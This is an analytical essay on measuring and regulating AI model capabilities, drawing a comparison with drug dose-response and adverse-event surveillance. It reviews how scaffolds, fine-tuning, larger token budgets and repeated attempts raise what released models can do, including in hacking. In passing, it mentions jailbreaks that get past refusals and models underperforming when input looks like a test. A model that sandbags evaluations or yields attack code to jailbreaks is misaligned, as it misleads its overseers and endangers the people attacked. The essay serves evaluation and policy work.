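Philosophers have long defined human abilities with a conditional. For example, a woman can swim if she would swim if she tried. By the same definition, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. Testers can look for attempts in the model's behaviour without assuming that it wants anything. Suppose a prompt instructs a model to answer "9.40" to everything, and a user asks when the next train leaves, which happens to be at 9.40. If the user then asks about another station and the answer is still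 9.40, the model was not working out train times. If the user merely rephrases the first question, a model that was working them out should give the same answer again. In the case of the two connected models, the weak one only outputs a forwarded question, so the capability it has under this definition is forwarding.

The conditional definition sets no limit on the time or resources needed to bring out an ability. If a prompt that nobody will discover for twenty years would bring out an ability, the model already has it. This is a sensible way to describe what training put into the weights, but a regulator also needs to know what people could do with the model this year. The two approaches also differ on fine-tuning. The conditional account treats a fine-tuned model as a new model, although an ability that appears after very little fine-tuning was probably already present in the original.

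*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training. R does not include this distinction because an attacker has no reason to care about it. As a result, when the budget is large enough that fine-tuning is hard to tell from training a new model, R provides little information about the released one. A regulator can address this by asking what the same money would achieve starting from another publicly available model.

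Definitions also differ on whether to average over prompts. *The Master Key Hypothesis* averages over them and requires the result to hold under small changes in wording. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 works 90 per cent of the time and the others never work. The average success rate is 0.09 per cent, but the maximum is 90 per cent. The average is more useful to a company choosing a model for customers who will phrase their questions differently. A safety regulator should look at the maximum, since anyone who finds the working prompt can post it online.

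Another paper, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), defines capability by the probability of success within a computing budget and sets a minimum level of reliability to exclude lucky guesses. That minimum makes sense for exam questions, but a user who can easily check each attempt, and has the computing budget for many, hardly needs reliability. Someone who wants attack code, for example, can run each attempt to see whether it works, and a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success in 500.

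### Why failure proves less than success

Sampling can show that a model knows something but cannot show that it doesn't. This rule goes back to the first users of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. *GPT-3* (2020), a post on arr.am about writing fiction with the model, says that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". To show how much wording matters, its author ran four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story, five times each.

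R is a maximum, so one properly checked success sets a lower bound on it, while a failure rules out only one method at one budget. To show that R is below some dangerous level, testers would have to show that every method in E(t) falls short of that level. A guarantee for next year would also have to cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Even a success needs careful interpretation, as the example of the 9.40 train shows, because a model that has memorised the answers to a test will pass it but fail when the questions change.

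Failure to elicit a capability is still some evidence about what other users can do. If a well-funded team spends three months on a model with fine-tuning and good tools and fails, a lone user with a chatbot subscription will probably fail this week. But that conclusion is only probable, and it goes out of date. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the limits that evaluations cannot overcome "within the current paradigm".

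Sharkey and colleagues hope researchers will eventually do better by studying a model's internal workings. If researchers could see that a model contained no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that it would be unable to explain how to make a biological weapon. In 2024, Sharkey and colleagues thought existing techniques were inadequate for making such predictions confidently. They also warn that a model without offensive cyber skills may acquire them from software documentation in its prompt, so predictions would have to account for the information the model is given.

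A failed test, then, is informative only if readers know how hard the testers tried. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's commitment to use fine-tuning, scaffolds and tools in its tests, with resources "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". This rightly sets b at the attacker's budget. But the assessment notes that the provider could have given more detail about those resources, including how much computation it spends on fine-tuning.

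Academic papers often leave out more than that. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Of the papers they could read in full, only 18.4 per cent gave the date of the test. Some recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Only 21.2 per cent of the papers on such models that they could read in full disclosed which setting the researchers had used. Yet roughly half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim that omits the elicitation set-up is only a claim about one test configuration. In the notation used here, such papers report a value of C and leave out e.

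### Propensity, refusal and updates

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. The two are easy to confuse because both affect test scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a model with good communication skills that may fail at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. The paper reports tests of four propensities, including risk aversion and a habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. Models with similar capabilities performed differently depending on these propensities.

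Users can often change a model's propensity by instructing it. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), testers do this as part of the method, using standing instructions to shift a system along a scale from −3 to +3 and scoring its responses. A low propensity for harm therefore protects people from a model's default behaviour, but much less from a user who can write its instructions.

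Refusal is the propensity that matters most here. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and an automatic marker may score a refusal as zero, the same as an incompetent answer. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 requests for attack code, attempts the other ten and succeeds at eight. Its score is 8 per cent, but it succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts. If those ten requests were typical, someone who got around the refusals could expect a success rate near 80 per cent. Sharkey and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 usually refused to produce offensive content, but users who "jailbroke" it, or got past its refusals, showed that it could. A model might also do worse when its input looks like a test, and that drop in performance is harder to detect than a refusal.

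All of this can happen with the weights unchanged. When a provider updates the weights, w changes, and R may go up or down even if nobody has learned anything new. The product may keep its name, as Eprex did. If the provider announces the update, regulators could compare reports from before and after it, as they can for drugs. They cannot do this for a better scaffold, because the version number stays the same.

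### The comparison with dose and response

There is a good reply to all this, which is that weights are as fixed as a molecule. When a patient doubles her dose and feels twice the effect, nobody concludes that the drug has changed. Pharmacologists describe a fixed drug with a varying effect by means of a dose-response curve, and perhaps a model needs nothing more than that. The parallel is fairly detailed:

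| Medicine | AI model |
|---|---|
| Molecule | Weights |
| Dose | Budget |
| Route and preparation | Prompt and scaffold |
| Other medicines taken | Tools |
| Patient's body | Task and setting |

A common form of the curve is

effect = M × d / (h + d)

where d is the dose, M the greatest effect the drug can have and h the dose that gives half of it. If M is 100 and h is 10 milligrams, 10 milligrams give an effect of 50, 20 give 67 and 40 give 80. Each doubling adds less than the one before.

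When the elicitation method is fixed, a model can behave in much the same way. Asking for ten draft itineraries and keeping the best may help a lot, and going from ten to fifty may help less. Liu also notes that extra reasoning can stop helping once it reaches a limit in the task. A tester who knows the curve can estimate what a richer user would get by the same method.

A different method can produce a different curve with a higher ceiling. Without access to a timetable, for example, the family cannot reliably learn from a model which trains run on Sunday, however many drafts it produces. But a defender of the comparison can reply that drugs also have many curves, one for each way of taking them. Terfenadine had a new curve when taken with ketoconazole, and so did the opioid in Opana ER when the tablets were crushed or dissolved. One could define a molecule's reachable effect as the largest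 effect that any known way of taking it can produce. With the molecule and the body held fixed, this could not fall either.

This objection succeeds as a point about definitions. People learn to get more out of drugs and most tools without changing them, so this alone can't explain why surveillance would work for drugs and fail for AI models. To support the argument, the second premise has to be a claim about how quickly people find new methods, how few resources they need to find them, and how much each method changes the result.

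### What still differs

The set of elicitation methods is open-ended because AI researchers can list the kinds of method but cannot predict how much a scaffold nobody has written yet will help. The number of possibilities alone would not prove this, because pharmacologists cope with more. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments gives about 10^94 possible prompts of twenty fragments, while 1,000 medicines can be combined in about 10^301 ways. Pharmacologists understand enough mechanisms to predict many of the interactions without testing each one. AI researchers have no comparable understanding of elicitation, though this may change as they learn more about how models work.

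Methods are also easy to copy. A prompt or scaffold is a file, and it should work about as well for the second user as for the first because both run the same weights, whereas two patients may metabolize the same drug differently. People also copy recipes for tampering with tablets, but everyone who follows one still needs a supply of tablets. But a prompt written for one AI model may do little for another, an expensive method is still expensive to run after it is copied, and the provider of a hosted model can block a prompt once it becomes known.

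Software can search for new methods without much human help. At a cent per trial, testing 10,000 prompts costs $100, and a program can run overnight, keeping the best prompts and trying variations of them. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a system in which one model sets tasks for another and reports surprising results. Drug companies also automate the screening of molecules in the lab, but they eventually have to give a drug to people to learn what it does to them. Automatic search works best for AI tasks where a program can check the answer, such as breaking into a test computer. It helps much less with a plan for making a pathogen, which nobody can check without carrying it out.

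Finally, a small gain in reliability can push a model past a danger threshold. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, the model completes each with probability p, and any failure ruins the attack. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is p^10. The attack then works about one time in nine at 80 per cent per step, one in three at 90 per cent, and nine in ten at 99 per cent. Some drugs also have a narrow gap between a safe dose and a toxic one, but each patient has to cross it separately. If someone publishes a scaffold that raises a model from 80 to 90 per cent per step, anyone else who can run the model can start from 90 per cent.

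## How much more a released model can be made to do

Researchers could directly test how fast and how cheaply people improve on a released model by running it on a fixed set of tasks on its release day, using the best known set-up. A year later, they would run the same weights on the same tasks with the same budget, using the best set-up known by then. Any improvement beyond chance would be growth in reachable capability.

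Researchers have rarely measured how much more a model can be made to do over time after its release. They usually compare two set-ups on one model at about the same time. If nobody knew of the better set-up or could afford it when the model came out, its better result is evidence of growth after release. If both set-ups were already available, a careful tester could have tried both before release, and the difference shows that the original testing was incomplete.

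### What users had found by 2023

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) collected early examples of what they call post-deployment enhancements. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting. If a user adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to a question, a language model writes out its reasoning before answering and solves more problems. This requires no new software, only the extra text.

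The list also includes fine-tuning and giving a model a calculator or a search engine. For example, a model can learn to detect propaganda by being fine-tuned on labelled samples of it. People had begun to use one language model to write and compare prompts for a task, and others were building models into larger programs with toolkits such as LangChain.

Users found new faults as well. Years after GPT-3's release, one discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues also quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do.

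We can't infer from a list of successes how often users make such discoveries or how much a typical one improves a model's performance. Some of these gains can also be made only once. For example, developers now train many models to reason step by step by default, so users of those models no longer have to discover that improvement themselves.

### Converting gains into training compute

Gains on different tasks are hard to compare, since ten percentage points on a maths test may be worth more or less than ten on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted them into training compute, the computation that a developer spends on creating a model. Models with more training compute generally perform better, so one can ask how much more of it would have produced the same improvement. Their measure,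 the compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its performance, p.
2. Apply the enhancement to a model trained with the same C and measure its performance, p′.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p′.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In their toy example, the gain is 5. Suppose, for example, that a model trained with 10 units of compute scores 40 per cent on a test, and a new way of prompting raises this to 55 per cent. If a model without the new prompt needs 50 units to score 55 per cent, then on this test the prompt helps as much as multiplying the training compute by five, and the gain is C′/C = 50/10 = 5.

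Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a bigger one without it, and ran no experiments of their own. In one case, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, fine-tuned to judge solutions, picked the one to submit. This pair beat a model with 175 billion weights that submitted a single answer. The bigger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

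Where they found no such pair, they sometimes interpolated. In another maths experiment, using 200 times as much training compute raised the score by 20 points, while a better way of training the judge raised it by 8. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the better method is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

They sorted the techniques into five kinds. The table gives one example of each, with their estimates.

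| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that tries out and revises its own code | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
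| Choosing a solution | A judge picks the best of 100 | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. They estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000, which a medium-sized company can afford, and 0.01 per cent is $5,000, which many individuals can. Davidson and colleagues therefore raised the same objection to rules based on training compute that Ansari made three years later.

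The method has serious weaknesses, and the researchers point out most of them. A large gain may mean only that extra training barely improves scores on that test. One of their formulas gives a gain as high as 1.2 million for fine-tuning on the cleaned papers and taking the most common of many answers, and they call some of these figures implausibly high. They probably overestimated the gain from chain of thought too, since the large model in that comparison was trained on too little text for its size. They found smaller gains with data from newer models.

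The gains were often narrow. The model in the first row of the table also had a translation tool but translated no better than before. A technique that looks up similar passages of text had a gain of 43 on one dataset and almost none on two others. Scaffolds raise a different problem. For many agents C′ doesn't exist, because a bare language model can't run code or browse the web however long its developer trains it.

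Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in any single estimate but find the estimates informative taken together. This is only partly convincing, because averaging reduces random errors but not a bias that pushes every estimate in the same direction. The researchers whose papers they used had such a bias, since they had a reason to pick tests on which their own technique did well.

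Davidson and colleagues also couldn't say what happens when people combine techniques. Two tenfold gains would make a hundredfold gain if they multiplied, but the researchers suspect that returns diminish. Progress can also be irregular. In one example from their review, six successive changes to a programming model called AlphaCode raised its success rate from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent overall, even though three of them lowered it.

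### Longer runs and larger budgets

A user can also get more out of a model just by letting it work for longer. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the results of hacking exercises in which each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. Testers had usually set much lower limits, because earlier models soon got stuck and gained little from extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which also covers parallel tests by the company Irregular, reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. For about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

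The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Going from 2.5 to 5 million tokens therefore raised it about as much as going from 25 to 50 million, although the second step added ten times as many tokens. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. Those costs add up for a tester who has to run many tasks many times, but someone who needs to succeed only once can easily afford them.

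AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the work to other fields and expresses the results for hacking as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, the estimated horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

A low token limit reduces measured performance most on long tasks, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time the task would take a person. Long tasks get cut off before the agent finishes and count as failures. In one of AISI's exercises, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens could break through a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

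AISI found similar effects outside hacking. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tests by about 25 per cent, and budgets of up to 5 million improved results on a test of mathematics and other academic subjects by about 22 per cent. But on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps little where feedback is weak or absent. A model writing software can run it, read the error message and try again, whereas a model giving medical advice has no patient to observe.

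There are other reasons for caution. The horizons come from fitted curves, and AISI says its samples in the first study were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure the true success rates precisely. Other researchers' results suggest that the gains may not continue for every software task at very high budgets. Evaluators can also overspend, because the average cost of a success falls at first as the budget grows but rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong.

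All of these comparisons concern what a model could already do on the day of the test. If computing gets cheaper, they also suggest how much more users will be able to do with the same model over time. For example, if token prices halve, the $10 that paid for an average attempt will buy twice as many tokens, and people with small budgets will be able to do what only richer users could do before. This applies most directly to open-weight models, which anyone can run on the cheapest hardware available, whereas the provider of a hosted model decides whether to pass on the savings.

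However, AISI also found that newer models gained much more from large budgets than older ones, many of which levelled off quickly. This counts against the second premise. If the pattern holds, the models that have been on the market longest benefit least from cheaper computing, and much of the rapid progress people see comes from new weights.

### Fifty attempts at five per cent

Repeating an unreliable method can make up for its low success rate, as in the earlier example of attack code. If a model completes a task with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

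1 − (1 − q)^k.

If a model succeeds at a task on 5 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries the task only once will most likely see it fail, but the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent.

The formula assumes that failures carry no penalty, that the user can recognise a success, and that the attempts are independent. If the user cannot check the fifty results and picks one at random, the chance of picking a correct one is still 5 per cent.

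A failed attempt may also alert the owner of the target, who then shuts the attacker out. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and each failure a 10 per cent risk of alerting the owner, the chance of ever succeeding is at most 0.05/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 34 per cent, however many attempts the attacker had planned.

Attempts are often not independent either, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If a model solves half the tasks in a set 10 per cent of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 5 per cent, as before. After fifty attempts at each task, it will have solved almost all of the first half and none of the second, so the success rate levels off at about 50 per cent instead of reaching 92. The average for single attempts is the same in both cases, so a tester has to repeat each task to tell them apart.

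Computer security meets the conditions better than most fields. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, point out that it is usually obvious whether an attack has worked, and that attackers have strong financial reasons to keep trying. They contrast an attacker who has a copy of a program, and can restart from the same point as often as they like, with one facing a live login page, which may lock the account after several wrong guesses. The second attacker has to succeed almost at once, so they set k, the number of attempts, at 1, which removes the advantage of retrying.

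### Improvement on a small budget

Wei and colleagues then measured how far an attacker with little money could improve an agent, meaning a model inside a scaffold. They started with an open-weight programming model with 32 billion weights and limited the attacker to 8 hours on one high-end graphics processor, which costs less than $36 to rent for that time. The attacker could not use a stronger model or any outside information.

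The tasks came from a hacking competition for high-school students. In each one the agent had to find a hidden string, which proved that it had succeeded. After removing ten tasks that nobody could solve, Wei and colleagues set aside 54 for developing improvements and kept 36 for the final test. They tried five changes:

- making more attempts at each task;
- allowing more steps within each attempt;
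- having the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure;
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts;
- having the model redesign the scaffold's workflow.

The original agent solved an average of 58 per cent of the test tasks in a single attempt. The best change, rewriting the prompt after each failure, raised this to above 81 per cent, a relative gain of more than 40 per cent, or about eight more tasks out of 36. Each rewrite needed only one extra request to the model.

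Part of this improvement comes from the scoring. The 58 per cent is the success rate for one attempt, whereas the improved figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The comparison is fair for an attacker who can retry freely, but it doesn't mean that each attempt became 40 per cent better. An attacker with only one chance benefits only from changes made in advance, such as fine-tuning and a new workflow, and those changes used more of a small budget.

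Fine-tuning on surprisingly little data, just 33 of the model's own successes, improved its performance on tasks it had not seen. When Wei and colleagues doubled the number of passes through those examples, the model's answers became less varied, and it gained less from repeated attempts. Longer sessions also had diminishing returns, since the agent sometimes issued the same command repeatedly.

High-school exercises are much easier than attacks on well-defended companies, and an agent that starts at 58 per cent on easy tasks has a lot of room to improve. On the other hand, Wei and colleagues used simple methods and a tiny budget, and they note that real attackers could add web browsing or study the failures by hand. Their result is good evidence that small sums can matter, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a much larger sum.

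Fine-tuning a model on a bigger model's answers is also cheap. Anderljung and colleagues describe a Stanford group that spent less than $600 fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on answers from one of OpenAI's models, to try to recreate ChatGPT. This method can help a small model catch up, but Davidson and colleagues note that it can't improve the most capable models, because it requires a better model to learn from.

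OpenAI made a more determined attempt before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a well-resourced malicious user might. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology.

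The test came close to measuring what an attacker could make the model do within their budget. But the company was testing a product it wanted to release, and people who downloaded gpt-oss can try methods developed since summer 2025.

### One model in two harnesses

The largest recent difference between two set-ups comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small computer games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error, and scores higher by using fewer actions. People can solve all the games. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation behind the benchmark ran it in two harnesses (scaffolds) and published both sets of scores the same day.

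The foundation's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can keep notes from one move to the next, but only those that it chooses to write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

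| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Adapter. Even with reasoning switched off, it did better in the Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run, probably because the model didn't have to work out each game afresh at every move. More computation doesn't always help, since in the Standard harness Astra scored only half as much at low effort as it did with no reasoning.

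Both harnesses existed on launch day, so the 37-point difference does not reflect growth after release. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a news article about the two scores, notes that the Adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. Someone who had tested Astra only through the minimal interface would have greatly underestimated what a customer could do with it that day.

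The score also depends on the model. According to TNW, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness. Astra scored 55 points higher in the same harness, a larger gain than it got from a change of harness. But Gringras and Salahshoor cite 2024 work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that on some tasks differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. Which matters more evidently depends on the task and the models compared.

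Other teams have found large harness effects on weaker models. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports experiments on the benchmark's 25 public games with a harness called VISTA. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a basic version of VISTA, 59.3 with the full version, and 77.5 with a further version that also let the model write itself new skills and tools during play. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 with the same three versions. Both models scored about 80 per cent higher with the third version than with the basic one, but Terra's highest score was still below Opus's lowest.

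Developers can study the public games while designing a harness, so these scores may not carry over to unseen games. ARC Prize tested Astra on games outside the public set, which makes its comparison more trustworthy. But all the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Gains on one unchanged model over time

Claude Opus 5 is the recent case with the clearest dates. On 24 July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it led the ARC-AGI-3 ranking with 30.16 per cent. By September the chip maker NVIDIA had reported that the same model reached 100 per cent inside an agent system called AVO. If both figures are right and comparable, people learned to more than triple a released model's score in about two months without changing its weights.

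The two figures may not be fully comparable. NVIDIA reported the second figure itself while advertising its system. The first comes from a short testing window in which the foundation tried only one level of reasoning effort. Some of the improvement probably came from keeping the model's memory intact between moves, which developers already knew how to do in July. Isolating what people learned later would require comparing AVO with the best harness of July on the same unseen games and at the same cost.

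GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example of this problem. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes retesting the model, which had done badly, and letting it keep its reasoning between moves. Sol then spent less time on each action, learned better as a game went on, and scored much higher with the same weights. OpenAI says that its products already ran the model this way, so customers could do much the same with Sol before the retest as after it. The retest added to the public's knowledge of what Sol could do, although the higher score looks like what the second premise predicts.

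Some older cases are clearer because the method really was new. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and the experiment in which a second model judged 100 solutions followed in 2021. The maths gain that Davidson and colleagues put at more than 26 therefore came from an idea that appeared after models of that family had been announced. However, the researchers measured the old and new methods in a single paper, so their results show how much that one idea added but not how quickly such ideas arrive. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues listed the rate of improvement over time as a question for future research.

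Researchers have little data for estimating the combined effect of several settings. In a simple illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, a poor value for any one of nine settings leaves a model with 95 per cent of its performance. Poor values for all nine leave it with 0.95^9, or 63 per cent. If each leaves 90 per cent instead, the total falls to 39 per cent. Using published results, they calculated a combined figure of about 12 per cent. For four of the factors, however, they had to switch models as well as settings, so this figure mixes the gains from better elicitation with those from newer models. They also warn that the effects are not really independent.

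*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (October 2026) avoids some of these problems. Models build a harness for the games, receive feedback from five of them and may revise the harness twice. The researchers freeze all 81 versions and run each on games not used for feedback, in 2,025 tests altogether. They can therefore see when a revision makes things worse, which a company reporting only its best system has no reason to publish. Running frozen harnesses from different years on one old model would measure the growth claimed in the second premise.

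For now, the premise has good support in fields where a model can check its own work, such as programming, mathematics, hacking exercises and games. There, a released model can often do much more than it did in its first test, and improving it costs far less than training a new one. Little is known about how fast a model keeps improving after its first few months. The evidence is weaker still for work without quick feedback, and AISI found no gain from larger budgets in its medical test.

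## Why counting harms requires a stable object

The third premise is that surveillance by counting harms needs an object that stays comparable over time. Drug regulators use counts to judge whether a product has unusually many reports of a harm or, if there are none, how reassuring that is. Each question has a standard statistical calculation. Both calculations can give misleading results when the product changes, though they go wrong at different steps.

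### Comparing one product's reports with all the others

A database of spontaneous reports doesn't show how many people took a drug without trouble, so staff can't divide cases by users to get a risk. Instead, they compare reports with other reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple way to do this with Britain's Yellow Card database. The proportional reporting ratio compares an event's share of one product's reports with its share of the reports for all other products.

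Take the blood-pressure drug and the patient with jaundice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the database holds these reports:

| | Jaundice | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | A = 41 | B = 984 | 1,025 |
| All other drugs | C = 5,000 | D = 495,000 | 500,000 |

The ratio is

PRR = [A / (A + B)] / [C / (C + D)] = (41 / 1,025) / (5,000 / 500,000) = 0.04 / 0.01 = 4.

Jaundice accounts for 4 per cent of the reports on the new drug and 1 per cent of the reports on other drugs, a ratio of 4. Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic, used to screen out chance patterns, was at least 4. Here the statistic is about 92, so the result counts as a signal.

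When they applied these criteria to 15 new drugs with many reports, they found 481 signals. Seventy per cent were known reactions, and 13 per cent probably came from the patients' underlying disease. The remaining 17 per cent, about 80 signals, needed further work.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a draft for consultation, uses almost the same thresholds but says that no "gold standard" exists. A low threshold gives staff too many false alarms, and a high one makes them miss real problems. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* points out that disproportionality measures can show only that people report an event more often than expected. A ratio of 4 therefore does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of jaundice.

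The calculation depends on stability because the table combines reports from all dates. Suppose a similar database for AI models exists, and 1 per cent of the reports on all other models concern working attack code. For eleven months one model has the same share, 11 reports out of 1,100. In December someone publishes a scaffold that is good at hacking, and 10 of that month's 100 reports concern attack code. December's ratio is 10. Over the whole year, however, the model has 21 such reports out of 1,200, which gives a ratio of 1.75. This is below the threshold, so the full-year ratio does not reveal December's tenfold increase.

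Staff could catch this by calculating the ratio every month, but the case in the bottom row of the table would be harder to catch. If the new scaffold works equally well with every model, attack code may rise from 1 to 10 per cent of reports for all of them at once, while the ratio for each model stays at 1. The European Medicines Agency warns of a similar effect, called masking, in which reports on other products hide a link between a drug and a side effect. The comparison group for medicines is fairly steady, because a discovery about how to take one drug rarely changes the effects of thousands of others.

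### What a record without harm rules out

Surgeons used to report series of keyhole operations with no serious injuries and conclude that the technique was safe. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a rule that James Hanley published in 1983. If none of N patients suffers an event, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/N.

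The derivation takes a few lines. If each patient has the same risk p, and the operations are independent, the chance that all N escape is (1 − p)^N. The largest risk that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good once N exceeds about 30, and it gives the figure of 1 in 1,000 for a drug trial with 3,000 participants.

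Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations. No patient in any of them had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The results were still compatible with these outcomes occurring in up to 4 in 1,000 operations for the largest series and up to 12 in 100 for the smallest.

The derivation assumes that every patient has the same risk, which is never true. But if the risks differ, a clean record is never more likely than it would be if everyone had the average risk, so 3/N is still a valid limit on the average risk of the patients already treated. The same holds for an AI model whose risk rose steadily through the year, provided that people reported every harm. The assumption of a constant rate is essential only when applying the limit from last year's record to next year.

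### Which reports belong together

Before anyone can count to N, they have to decide what they are counting. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether governments could license advanced AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. One condition it identifies is that the regulator can define the regulated unit. For medicines this unit is the molecule, "even more than the firm", and the law helps define it through categories such as the investigational new drug.

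Carpenter and Ezell are mainly interested in approval, but they apply the point to later evidence as well. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients with one molecule, or with one model of hip implant, because both the product and the experience are similar enough from case to case. They call such cases "commensurable". When an incident report changes the assessment of one AI system, a regulator has to know which other systems the finding applies to. This gets harder as people fine-tune models and build scaffolds around them, since both can change the risk. Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown regulation to be impossible, and that policy and research may reduce the problem, perhaps through methods that make models harder to modify.

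Suppose one model runs in 5,000 different scaffolds. A regulator could treat the weights as the unit and pool the sessions from every scaffold. One million sessions without harm would then limit the average harm rate to 3 per million. But this would count a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that probes company networks as the same product, and the average would describe neither. If 990,000 of the sessions were letter drafting, only 10,000 would be the more dangerous network probing, which is enough to rule out a rate above 3 in 10,000 for that use.

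Or the regulator could treat each combination of weights and scaffold as a unit. If the sessions are spread evenly, each combination has 200, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5 per cent, on the rate of serious harm. Nobody would find that reassuring. Splitting the record makes the reports easier to compare, but here it also makes the limit 5,000 times looser.

Signal detection has the same problem. If 60 harms are scattered at random over 5,000 scaffolds, hardly any scaffold will have the three cases that Evans and colleagues required. But if all 60 come from one scaffold, splitting the reports by scaffold identifies it immediately, much as splitting reports did with the contaminated heparin.

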